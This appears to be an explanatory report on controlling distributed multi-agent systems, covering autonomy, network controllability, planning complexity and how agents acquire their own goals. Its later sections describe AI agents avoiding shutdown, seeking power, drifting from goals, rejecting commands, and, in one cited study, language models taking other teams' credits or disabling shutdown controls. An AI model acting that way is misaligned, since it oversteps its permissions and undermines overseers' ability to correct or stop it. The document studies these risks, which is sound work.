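# Controllability of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems and Conflict Between Agents' Own Goals and Their Designers' Implicit Goals

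## Agents, goals and control: the basic concepts

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and affect one another's results. An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998), a survey of the field, describes agents that do jobs as small as filtering one person's email and as large as air-traffic control. Research on groups of agents goes back at least to 1980, when the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence met at MIT. Such groups are hard to control because often nobody directs the whole group from one place, and because some agents can set their own goals, which may conflict with something their designers wanted but never wrote down.

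In an invented example, a hospital runs 100 robots that carry supplies between floors, and its staff instruct them to deliver quickly. Nobody writes down that the lifts must stay free for patients, because the staff take it for granted. Some of the robots then adopt a goal that no person gave them, which is to hold a lift.

### Agents and distributed systems

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, as Jennings and colleagues admit. They define it as a computer system, placed in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Being placed in an environment means that the system senses its surroundings and acts on them directly. MYCIN, a well-known expert system, did neither, since a user typed in the facts and received advice. Autonomy means only that the system acts without direct intervention from people or other agents, and controls its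 own actions and internal state. A thermostat is autonomous in this sense, but it is not an agent under this definition because it lacks flexibility, which requires a system to respond to changes in good time, take the initiative and interact with other agents and people.

The term "design objectives" implies that an agent's aims are the ones its designers had for it. The trouble in the invented hospital begins when this isn't true.

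A distributed system is one in which no single part holds all the information or makes all the decisions. Jennings and colleagues define multi-agent systems more strictly, by four characteristics: each agent has a limited view of the problem, no part controls the whole, the data are spread across many places, and the agents compute asynchronously. If a central computer planned every movement of the invented hospital fleet, all 100 robots would have a single decision-maker. The fleet would be distributed if each robot instead chose its own actions, knowing only its load, its corridor and the state of the nearest lift, because no person or machine would then have the full picture. A swarm is a large group that coordinates in this way, with little or no central direction.

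### Dividing up one goal, or living with many

Early researchers on groups of agents mostly started with a problem and looked for ways to divide it among the agents. Durfee, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, describes this field, distributed problem solving, as the study of getting agents to work together well on problems that need collective effort. In the Contract Net protocol, a standard example, an agent announces a task, other agents reply with honest estimates of how well they could do it, and the best bidder gets the job. The bidder is not paid. Durfee and Rosenschein point out in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* that agents in such systems don't question why they should work for one another, because their designers made them willing.

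"Multi-agent system" once meant only a system whose agents each pursue their own goals. Researchers in that tradition borrowed from economics and game theory the assumption that each agent seeks its own benefit, and asked under what conditions such agents would still tell the truth, keep agreements and share resources. Steiner and Müller (1991), in *Modeling Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Worlds*, reported that the field was moving away from a common global goal and towards agents with unrelated goals. The term now also covers systems whose agents share a goal, but the distinction still matters a good deal for control.

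Durfee and Rosenschein find no clean line between distributed problem solving and multi-agent systems. They consider three assumptions that might mark a system as distributed problem solving, namely that the agents are benevolent, that they have a common goal, or that they have a single designer, and find problems with each. Contestants share the goal of holding a competition but have opposite goals about who wins it. A single designer may set a few laws for agents that otherwise differ in every respect. Benevolent agents still get in one another's way. In the Contract Net, for example, an important task can go unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy with work that others could have done. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone which kind of system it is.

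The same goes for a nurse in the invented hospital who finds a robot standing in a lift door. From the corridor, the nurse can't tell whether it is a helpful robot with poor timing or one with a goal of its own.

Wan, Braspenning and Vreeswijk, in *Limits to Ground Control in Autonomous Spacecraft*, treat the two kinds as ends of a continuum. Designers at one end start from the organisation and fit the agents to it, while those at the other start from the individual agents and let cooperation follow. The invented fleet starts near the distributed problem solving end, because it has one owner and one job to share out. It moves towards the other end as robots acquire their own goals, which can happen even if a single designer built the fleet and nobody redesigns it.

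### Three degrees of autonomy

Kinds of autonomy differ in what the agent gets to decide. The least autonomous agent carries out a given plan, such as taking a box along a specified corridor and then up in a specified lift. A more autonomous agent is given a goal, such as getting the box to the ward, and chooses the route itself. The most autonomous agent sets its own goals.

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish precisely between carrying out a plan and choosing the means. A client delegates a task to a contractor. The task is a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should bring about. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects only execution. In open delegation, the client specifies a result or an abstract action, and the contractor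 finds the plan. The client may also let the contractor decide when to act. In their view, some openness is unavoidable because clients often lack the local, up-to-date knowledge needed for a full specification, and even an agent with a fixed plan has to adjust its movements as it goes. Their account does not extend to goal setting, and it expressly excludes agents that have their own goals to pursue and the conflicts that would follow.

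In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe define an agent as autonomous, in their strong sense, if it generates its own goals. Many researchers instead equate autonomy with independence, which comes in degrees, so the more help an agent needs, the less autonomous it is. Luck and colleagues find this notion useful in practice but hold that independence is a different property from autonomy. An agent may set its own goal and still need help to achieve it.

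Their framework, SMART, describes anything in the world by four sets: its attributes, the actions it can perform, its goals and its motivations.

| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Object | The set of possible actions is not empty |
| Agent | An object whose set of goals is not empty |
| Autonomous agent | An agent whose set of motivations is not empty |

The term "agent" is very broad here. A knife is an object, but while someone cuts a steak with it, it counts as that person's agent because it serves the person's goal. A robot that rivets panels onto an aircraft is also an agent, but it is autonomous only if it has motivations. The category of autonomous agents is needed because some agents must produce goals. If every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would never end.

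A motivation is a lasting preference that leads to goals but does not itself describe a state to reach. Luck and colleagues give the example of greed, which may lead to the goal of robbing a bank. They write a motivation as a triple (m, v, b), where m is its kind, v is a number for its strength, and b indicates whether that strength is fixed or varies. Hunger, for instance, grows until the agent eats. In one simple version, a motivation prompts action once its strength passes a threshold. The agent then searches a store of known goals and picks those that best serve its motivations, excluding any that conflict with goals it already has. A robot in the invented hospital might work this way. Its motivation for speed would strengthen as deliveries ran late, until the robot retrieved the goal of holding a lift. Agents can also get goals from sources other than motivations.

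An older article, *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (Covrigaru and Lindsay, 1991), uses a different criterion for autonomy. It argues that a dog seems autonomous because it has several top-level goals to choose among, while a chess computer does not because it has only one, even though it is far better at chess. An autonomous system does not need to create new goals. A person who chooses between watching television at home and going to the cinema makes an autonomous choice, even though both options already existed. Subgoals do not count, since any problem-solving program produces them while pursuing another goal.

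Covrigaru and Lindsay start from a standard definition of a goal as a pair G = (s, F), where s is the system's current state and F is a set of final states that does not include s. The goal ends when the system reaches any state in F. They then point out that this definition leaves out an important class of goals. When a mother asks her child to wash the dishes in the sink, the goal ends once the dishes are clean. When a butler tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinets, the goal never ends, and it becomes active again whenever the cabinets run low. Covrigaru and Lindsay call the child's goal achievable and the maid's homeostatic, and regard homeostatic goals as typical of autonomous systems.

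The two accounts are similar. Luck and colleagues speak of generating goals, but their agents retrieve goals from a store, which is close to choosing from an existing set. Both accounts also face a more sceptical objection. Covrigaru and Lindsay themselves argue that a deterministic system's initial structure determines every goal it will ever have. Wan and colleagues go further and argue that an artificial agent's goals always depend on its designer's goals, even if the designer picked the agent's goals at random, so a machine can at best be "quasi-autonomous". This objection may well be right about where goals ultimately come from, but the practical problem remains, because a designer can indirectly cause a goal without having chosen, foreseen or wanted it.

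For questions of control, the useful test is whether a person gave the agent its goal. A self-generated goal is one that an agent adopts without a person giving it, whether the agent derived it, invented it or took it from another agent. Goal autonomy is the ability to set such goals, beyond choosing the means to goals that someone else set. The boundary between choosing means and setting goals is sometimes blurred. If a robot in the invented hospital holds a lift for the length of one delivery, it has chosen a means. If it keeps a lift at its floor whether or not it has anything to carry, it has a homeostatic goal that persists between deliveries, and is no longer just choosing a means.

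### What designers write down and what they mean

An explicit goal is what the designer wrote down, as an instruction, a reward or a test. An implicit goal is what the designer wanted and would have insisted on if asked, but did not write down. The managers of the invented hospital would insist that patients not be kept waiting for a lift, so that is an implicit goal. They might also like the robots to be quieter, but if they wouldn't insist on it, quietness is only a mild preference.

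The terms "explicit" and "implicit" can describe the goals designers have for a system, but Covrigaru and Lindsay use them for goals that belong to the system itself. An explicit goal is one that the system represents and can manipulate. An implicit goal, such as improving through learning, is part of how the system works and need not be among the goals it represents.

Falcone and Castelfranchi come near this distinction in their scale of help. A contractor that gives literal help does exactly what the client delegated. In hyper-critical help, at the far end of the scale, the contractor adopts interests that the client failed to take into account and departs from the delegated task to serve them. If a robot in the invented hospital gave up a lift to a patient and so arrived late, it would be giving hyper-critical help. They acknowledge, however, that the more an agent reasons and plans for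 itself, the more likely it is to do something other than what the client expected.

Goal integrity is the degree to which the goals that agents act on still serve what the designers intended. It covers both explicit and implicit goals, so a fleet can meet every written target and still have poor goal integrity.

### Two meanings of controllability

In control theory, controllability is a mathematical property. A system is controllable if the available inputs can move it from any state to any other, which depends on where the inputs enter and how the system's parts influence one another. In the practical sense, controllability is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a system in time. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, covers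 this practical sense. The controller who intervenes may be a human or another external agent, and ideally control passes to that controller within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity.

A system can have either property without the other. Suppose that some sequence of commands would bring the invented fleet from any arrangement to any other, but that the sequence takes forty minutes. The fleet is controllable in the formal sense, but the commands are too slow to clear a lift for a patient who needs it immediately. Suppose instead that the staff have only a switch that halts every robot at once. They can stop the fleet in time, but they cannot steer it, so they could not move a robot that halted in a lift.

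Practical controllability also depends on how agents respond to orders. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to accept correction or shutdown by those entitled to order it. The spacecraft that Wan and colleagues propose would have rather little corrigibility, because it would test each command from the ground against a core of fixed high-level goals set by humans. It would reject commands that served those goals less well than its existing plans, so ground control would have to cooperate with the craft instead of commanding it. Such a craft might serve its designers' purposes for years and then refuse an order because they had changed their minds.

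Luck and colleagues argue that if autonomy means generating one's own goals, then by definition nobody can control an agent's autonomy from outside. Designers can still choose the agent's motivations, which places the control inside the agent before it starts work.

### Where the conflict lies

In the invented hospital the goals sit as follows.

| Goal | Kind | Who holds it | Where it is on record |
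|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver supplies quickly | Explicit | The designers | In the robots' instructions |
| Keep the lifts free for patients | Implicit | The designers | Nowhere |
| Hold a lift | Self-generated | Some of the robots | In those robots' own goals, if anywhere |

A robot that holds a lift acts against the goal in the middle row, but no robot has a record of that goal. The robot is not disobeying anyone, and it may well deliver faster, which is an improvement by the only standard anyone wrote down.

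When agents in a distributed system can set their own goals, one agent may adopt a goal that contradicts what the designers meant. Other agents may then adopt it too, and the group may act on it while every agent still follows its written instructions. It is possible that no single agent or person has enough information to notice this, and anyone who does notice may be unable to reverse it in time. Forbidding agents to set goals would remove this source of conflict, but also much of the local judgement that makes autonomous agents useful. The problem is how much goal autonomy people can give a group of agents while preserving goal integrity and remaining able, in practice, to correct the group.

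## When a few inputs can steer a whole network

The staff of the hypothetical hospital could not steer 100 robots by hand, but they might hope to command a few and have the rest follow. Control theory gives an exact condition for when this can work. The condition assumes that the rules for how the robots influence one another are fixed and known, so it fits poorly when agents have goals of their own.

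### The rank condition

A list of numbers, one for each agent, describes the group at any moment. Each number might be a robot's position along a corridor. Control theorists call this list the state. Two things change it: the agents' influence on one another, and signals from outside. In a linear model every effect is proportional to its cause and the effects add up, which gives

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is the state, x′ is its rate of change and u is the list of outside signals. The matrix A records how strongly each agent's number affects the rate of change of every other agent's number, and B records which agents the signals reach directly. The system is controllable in the formal sense if, for any two values of x, some u takes x from the first to the second in finite time. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) compares this to driving a car, where a driver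 controls the speed and direction with a few pedals and a wheel.

Kalman's rank condition is the standard test. A signal first moves the agents it reaches directly, in the directions that B allows. Those agents move their neighbours, which adds the directions in AB, and the neighbours' neighbours add those in A²B. With N agents, nothing new appears after Aᴺ⁻¹B. The system is controllable exactly when all these directions together fill the space of possible states, which means that the matrix

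C = (B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B)

has rank N. The rank is the number of independent directions among the columns. If it falls short of N, some combination of the agents' numbers lies beyond the reach of any signal, however strong or well timed.

### One leader and two followers

Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009), in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, apply this test to groups in which most agents follow a simple rule and a few leaders ignore it. A follower moves at a rate equal to the sum of the gaps between itself and its neighbours, so it drifts towards their average. A leader takes whatever values an outside controller chooses. Three robots from the invented fleet, standing in a line, are enough to show how much controllability depends on the leader's position.

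Let the staff drive the robot at one end. Call its position u, the middle robot's position x₁ and the far robot's position x₂. Then

x₁′ = (u − x₁) + (x₂ − x₁) = −2x₁ + x₂ + u

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

So A has the rows (−2, 1) and (1, −1), and B is the column (1, 0). Their product AB is the column (−2, 1). The matrix with columns B and AB has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). Its determinant is 1, which is not zero, so its rank is 2 and the staff can steer the two followers to any pair of positions.

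Now let the staff drive the middle robot instead, with a follower on either side:

x₁′ = u − x₁

x₂′ = u − x₂

This time A has the rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1), B is (1, 1), and AB is (−1, −1), which is −B. The matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), so its determinant is −1 + 1 = 0 and its rank is 1. The staff have lost control of the gap between the followers, d = x₁ − x₂. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels u and leaves d′ = −d, so the gap shrinks as d(0)e⁻ᵗ whatever the leader does. If the followers start level, no signal can separate them.

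Rahmani and colleagues trace this to symmetry. If the two followers swapped places, the network would look the same from the leader's position, and this kind of symmetry around a single leader always makes the group uncontrollable. They also give an equivalent test, in which control fails whenever A has an eigenvector at right angles to every column of B, as (1, −1) is to (1, 1). Adding links does not necessarily help. If every robot averaged over every other, the followers would be interchangeable, and a single leader could steer only their average.

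The controllable arrangement has drawbacks too. Suppose both followers start at 0, and the staff want the far robot at 1 metre and the middle one back at 0 after one unit of time. The signal u = 8 + 6t − 23t² − 3t³ does this. To move one robot by one metre, the leader has to start 8 metres ahead of the followers and finish 12 metres behind where they started. Rahmani and colleagues note that their result holds only if nothing constrains the leaders' states, but the walls of a hospital corridor would limit where the leader can go. The far robot also doesn't stay at 1 metre. When it arrives, x₂′ = 0 − 1 = −1, so it is already rolling back. The followers can come to rest only where both are level with the leader.

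### Counting driver nodes

Calculation by hand is impractical for large networks because the strengths of the links are usually unknown, and a search for the smallest set of agents to drive would have to test 2ᴺ − 1 combinations for N agents. Liu and colleagues avoid both problems by using structural controllability, a concept from the 1970s that depends only on the pattern of links. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of non-zero strengths satisfies Kalman's condition, in which case almost every choice does.

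They then prove a rule for the minimum number of driver nodes, the nodes that need separate signals. The rule uses a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A node is matched if a link in the set points at it, and each unmatched node needs its own signal. If every node is matched, the network still needs one signal. In a chain of four nodes, the set includes all three links, so only the first node is unmatched and one driver is enough. In a star whose hub points at three other nodes, every link starts at the hub, so the set can include only one link and the network needs three drivers for its four nodes. A node can pass independent control on to only one of its neighbours, which is also why the leader in the middle of the line failed.

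Liu and colleagues applied the rule to 37 real networks, among them these:

| Network | Nodes | Share that must be drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger data set) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 67.7% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone users | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% |
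| Consulting firm | 46 | 4.3% |
| Manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% |

Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite, that gene networks would need few drivers because their purpose is control, and that social networks would need many because people might resist it. Driver nodes also tend not to be hubs. The number of drivers depends mainly on how many links run into and out of each node. When Liu and colleagues rewired each network at random but kept every node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the number of drivers barely changed. Sparse networks in which some nodes have far more links than others need the most drivers. In large random networks, the share of nodes that must be drivers falls roughly as e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node, so ten links per node would bring it below 1%.

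The last row of the table means that one person in a firm of 77 could in principle steer the other 76. Nobody tried this; the figure comes from applying a linear model to a map of who is connected to whom, and critics soon showed how much the figure depends on the model.

### One input, at a price

In the model behind these figures, a node that receives no input keeps its value forever, unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that real components rarely behave like this. Molecules degrade, and neurons return to a resting level. Adding a term −pᵢxᵢ for this behaviour gives every node a link to itself. Every node is then matched, so a single signal can control any network, whatever its layout, provided that every node lies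 downstream of the signal. Cowan and colleagues call this conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks and take it as a reason to doubt the whole approach.

A network with "one driver" can still need its control signal connected to many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes from driven nodes, which are the nodes a signal is connected to. When every node has a self-link, the matching rule yields one driver connected to all n nodes. In the invented fleet, that would be one command stream with 100 receivers.

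The line with its leader in the middle shows that a system may be formally controllable but hard to control in practice. Suppose one follower closes its gap to the leader at a rate of 1 and the other at a rate of 1.01. Then B = (1, 1.01), AB = (−1, −1.0201), and the determinant is −0.0101, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. But to pull the followers one metre apart within one unit of time, the leader would have to stand about 270 metres away, and it would drag both of them more than 170 metres along the corridor. Cowan and colleagues think it is more useful to know whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable, since engineers treat such systems as uncontrollable in practice.

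In *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, Liu and Barabási (2015) argue that the single-signal result depends on letting every node's own dynamics differ freely. If all the nodes have identical dynamics, including those dynamics in the model doesn't change the rank of C, so the network needs as many drivers as before. With two kinds of node, it needs the fewest drivers when half the nodes are of each kind. Both results are mathematically correct, but Liu and Barabási's seems the better guide for a fleet of robots built to one design, because small differences from wear or load would make the fleet controllable only in the sense of the 270-metre detour.

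Control energy is a general measure of the effort needed to steer a network. It is the integral of the squared size of the signal over the time of control, and it need not be energy in the physical sense. Liu and Barabási report that the energy needed in the most demanding direction grows as eᴺ when one node drives N, and as e^(N/N_D) when N_D nodes do. For 100 robots, one driver gives a factor of about 10⁴³, ten give about 22,000 and fifty give about 7. These factors describe how the energy grows, not the total needed, and other directions can require little energy. Allowing more time reduces the energy only up to a point. Even so, the minimum number of drivers is clearly a poor basis for planning.

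Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) argue in *Target control of complex networks* that controlling an entire network is typically neither feasible nor necessary, and they study how to control a chosen subset of nodes instead. The invented hospital, for example, only needs to move the few robots near a lift out of the way, not to place all 100 in arbitrary positions.

### Planning for agents that share a goal

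In the cases so far, someone outside the group sends signals as events unfold. A designer could instead work out in advance what each agent should do in every situation, and let the agents act on what they see. Working out such a plan is extremely hard even if all the agents want the same thing.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves this for a model called a DEC-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). The world is in one of finitely many states. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action, and their combined actions determine the probability of each possible next state and one reward for the whole group. A policy tells an agent what to do after each possible history of its own observations. The problem is to decide whether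 some combination of policies earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps.

How hard this is depends on who can see what:

| Who acts, and on what information | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One agent with partial information | PSPACE-complete: exact methods take exponential time in the worst case |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial information | NEXP-complete: provably no polynomial-time method |

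NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess the right answer and only had to check it. A computer that can't guess this way most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. With three or more agents, the problem stays NEXP-complete even if their combined observations would reveal the state exactly.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles from a given set can cover an n-by-n grid when rules restrict which tiles may sit next to each other. In the planning version, each of two agents sees a randomly chosen cell and names a tile for it without knowing the other's cell. The pair loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid covering. The agents can be certain of losing no points only if they have agreed beforehand on one valid covering of the entire grid.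 With n = 1,024, picking the cells takes 40 steps, but the covering has more than a million tiles.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief state. A single agent with partial information can summarize everything it has seen as one set of probabilities about the current state. Separate agents have seen different things, so no single summary of this kind works for all of them. If the invented robots could share every observation instantly and without using any resources, they would in effect be one agent with 100 bodies, and this part of the difficulty would disappear. With no time limit, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. A similar barrier applies to checking whether an arbitrary agent is corrigible.

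These are worst-case results about exact answers. They rule out a general, efficient method for computing the best plan in advance. Conflict isn't the cause, since every agent in the model has the same reward. The results don't show that the invented fleet would deliver supplies badly, and a hospital can manage with a plan that is good but not the best.

Once the agents' rewards differ, there may be no single best plan, so game theorists look for an equilibrium instead. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players who each move once, according to the complexity results collected in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. A correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared signal,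 can be computed in polynomial time for such games. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, so the robots in the invented fleet could settle into one in which every lift is taken.

### Where goals enter the equation

A robot's goal is not one of the numbers in x. It is part of the rule by which the robot moves, which puts it in A. Take the line of three invented robots again, with the leader at one end and the system fully controllable, and let the middle robot adopt the goal of holding a lift. If it is already at the lift, it stays there and stops responding to its neighbours:

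x₁′ = 0

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

Now B = (0, 0) and AB = (0, 0), so the rank has dropped from 2 to 0. The staff lost control of both robots because the middle one changed its goal. The far robot still follows its original rule exactly, but that rule now takes it to the lift. The middle robot has become a leader, though nobody appointed it. Rahmani and colleagues remark in a footnote that leaders might equally be called "nonconformist agents".

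The staff could try to restore control by adding signals. Under the matching rule, a robot that ignores all its neighbours has no incoming links, so it cannot be matched and needs a signal of its own. A new goal can cut all of a robot's incoming links at once, whereas Liu and colleagues' finding that most real networks can lose a link without needing more drivers applies to links failing one at a time. The added signal also works only if the robot accepts it. If the robot rejects it, as Wan and colleagues' spacecraft might, the robot's row of B is zero.

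Somebody would also have to notice that A had changed. Liu and Barabási write that prediction and control normally require an accurate map of the links, a description of the dynamics, and precise parameter values. Most complex systems lack at least one of these. Structural controllability can be assessed without knowing the link strengths, but it still requires a current map. Cowan and colleagues add that controllers rarely measure every state and must work from estimates. Goals are even harder to estimate, as with the robot that the nurse found in the lift door.

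Even with A fixed and known, controllability guarantees only that the system can reach a state that someone has specified. The staff of the invented hospital never specified that lifts should be free. Even if they had, reaching that state once would not be enough, because keeping lifts free is a homeostatic goal in Covrigaru and Lindsay's sense and has to hold all day. Cowan and colleagues point out that a system leaves any state it reaches unless that state is an equilibrium, and that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as quantities. One signal may therefore be enough to bring the fleet to any arrangement, but it can hold only one such quantity steady.

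*Is external control important for internal control?* (Busseniers, 2016) draws a distinction that applies to this gap between states and aims. An agent has external control if its actions affect what matters to another agent, and internal control if they affect what matters to itself. In one example, two agents care about different variables, and each holds constant the variable the other cares about. Both then have complete external control and no internal control. Similarly, the staff of the invented hospital could be able to move every robot but unable to shorten a patient's wait, because they do not know which movements would help.

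Busseniers also interprets Liu and colleagues' model as describing global control by changing agents' goals. That seems to overstate what the model does. A signal in u changes a robot's position but not the rule in A. If the staff use a signal to move a lift-holding robot into the corridor, it will head back to the lift when the signal stops.

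## How agents come to set their own goals

The lift-holding robot in the invented hospital returns to the lift because of a rule that none of the staff gave it. It could have acquired that rule in at least four ways.

| Source of the goal | What goes in | How the invented robot comes to hold a lift |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking down a task | One delivery | It needs a lift for the delivery and keeps it afterwards |
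| Instrumental reasoning | Any number of deliveries, now or later | Having a lift would help with nearly all of them |
| Built-in motivation | A signal that rewards new experience or growing skill | The door reacts in ways it can't yet predict, so it keeps practising |
| Another agent | A request, or a record of what another robot did | It agrees to hold the lift for a second robot, or copies one that already does |

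A nurse in the corridor would see the same behaviour each time, but the remedy depends on the cause.

### Subgoals that outlast their task

An agent given a large task breaks it into subgoals and revises them as conditions change. Problems arise when it keeps pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves the task.

Training can lead an agent to develop its own goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a game and developed a separate goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and encounter a wider range of environments, and notes that many known examples involve very simple systems.

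An agent can also keep pursuing a subgoal after it is no longer needed within a single long task, with no further training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using four language models that each managed a simulated investment fund. The written goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. As a temporary step towards that goal, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund met a set target, then return to cutting emissions. The researchers measured goal drift, the tendency to depart from the original goal over time, with two scores from 0 to 1. The action score compares the share of its budget that the agent put into low-emission stocks with the share in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.2. The inaction score covers high-emission stocks that the agent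 should have sold but kept.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through its actions in any of its 240 runs with a temporary goal. Even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), it drifted only slightly, through inaction. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift mostly stayed low. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense sentences, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seem to have repeated their earlier pattern of behaviour rather than forgotten a distant instruction. This explanation remains tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

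Evaluators also have no standard way to tell when a subgoal has gone wrong, though researchers have proposed several measures. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes its priorities, which is acceptable adaptation if the agent is responding to new intelligence but drift if it has misread its commanders' intent.

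### Goals that help with almost anything

Some subgoals are useful for so many tasks that an agent might pursue them whatever its task is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the term "convergently instrumental" for actions that help with a range of objectives. In Atari games, for example, staying alive helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one that is merely curious.

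In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using those resources efficiently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022).

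In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his five categories: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Goal-content integrity means that an agent keeps its own goals unchanged. This can work against goal integrity, as when an agent with high goal-content integrity but low goal integrity protects a harmful goal from correction.

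Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice some of them to gain a useful resource.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. In Thorstad's presentation of their model, the power of a state s is

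Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer.

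An invented example shows what "most" means here. A robot must choose between switching off for good and entering a ward with three places, where it can stay in any place or move between them. The four outcomes, being off or staying in one of the three places, each have a different reward. If the robot is patient enough, it goes to the outcome with the highest reward and stays there. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and being off has the highest reward in only 6 of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18.

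Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a closed network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the ward has three, the best outcome lies in Dreamland in 10 out of every 13 reward assignments. The counting argument then implies that designers can solve the problem by adding harmless states. Someone who objects that a sensible agent would treat all ten states as equivalent to being off can no longer use the number of states to predict behaviour. Thorstad adds that a real agent acts on the rewards it has, and that shuffled versions of them are little help in predicting what it will do.

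Other philosophers take positions in between. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would bias agents towards certain choices but not guarantee them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its final goals. He thinks the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

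Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. His objections are weaker against a modest version of the thesis, and the invented hospital example relies only on that version. In that example, a robot can leave a patient waiting by holding on to a lift because it might be useful later.

### How often agents take the useful shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested how often agents break rules to get something useful. They gave ten language models seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. One shortcut was to take credits from another team's budget without approval, and another was to disable the controls that would shut a machine down. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

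The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Comparing the versions shows what made a difference:

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Approved procedure blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rules about the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
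| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the approved procedure raised the number of runs in which the model took a shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. In most of the shortcut runs, the model had tried the approved procedure first. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The agents' behavior depended on whether the shortcut was useful and hardly at all on how important the task sounded, which supports the instrumental account. But the tasks were short, some shortcuts were not classic cases of seeking power or survival, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

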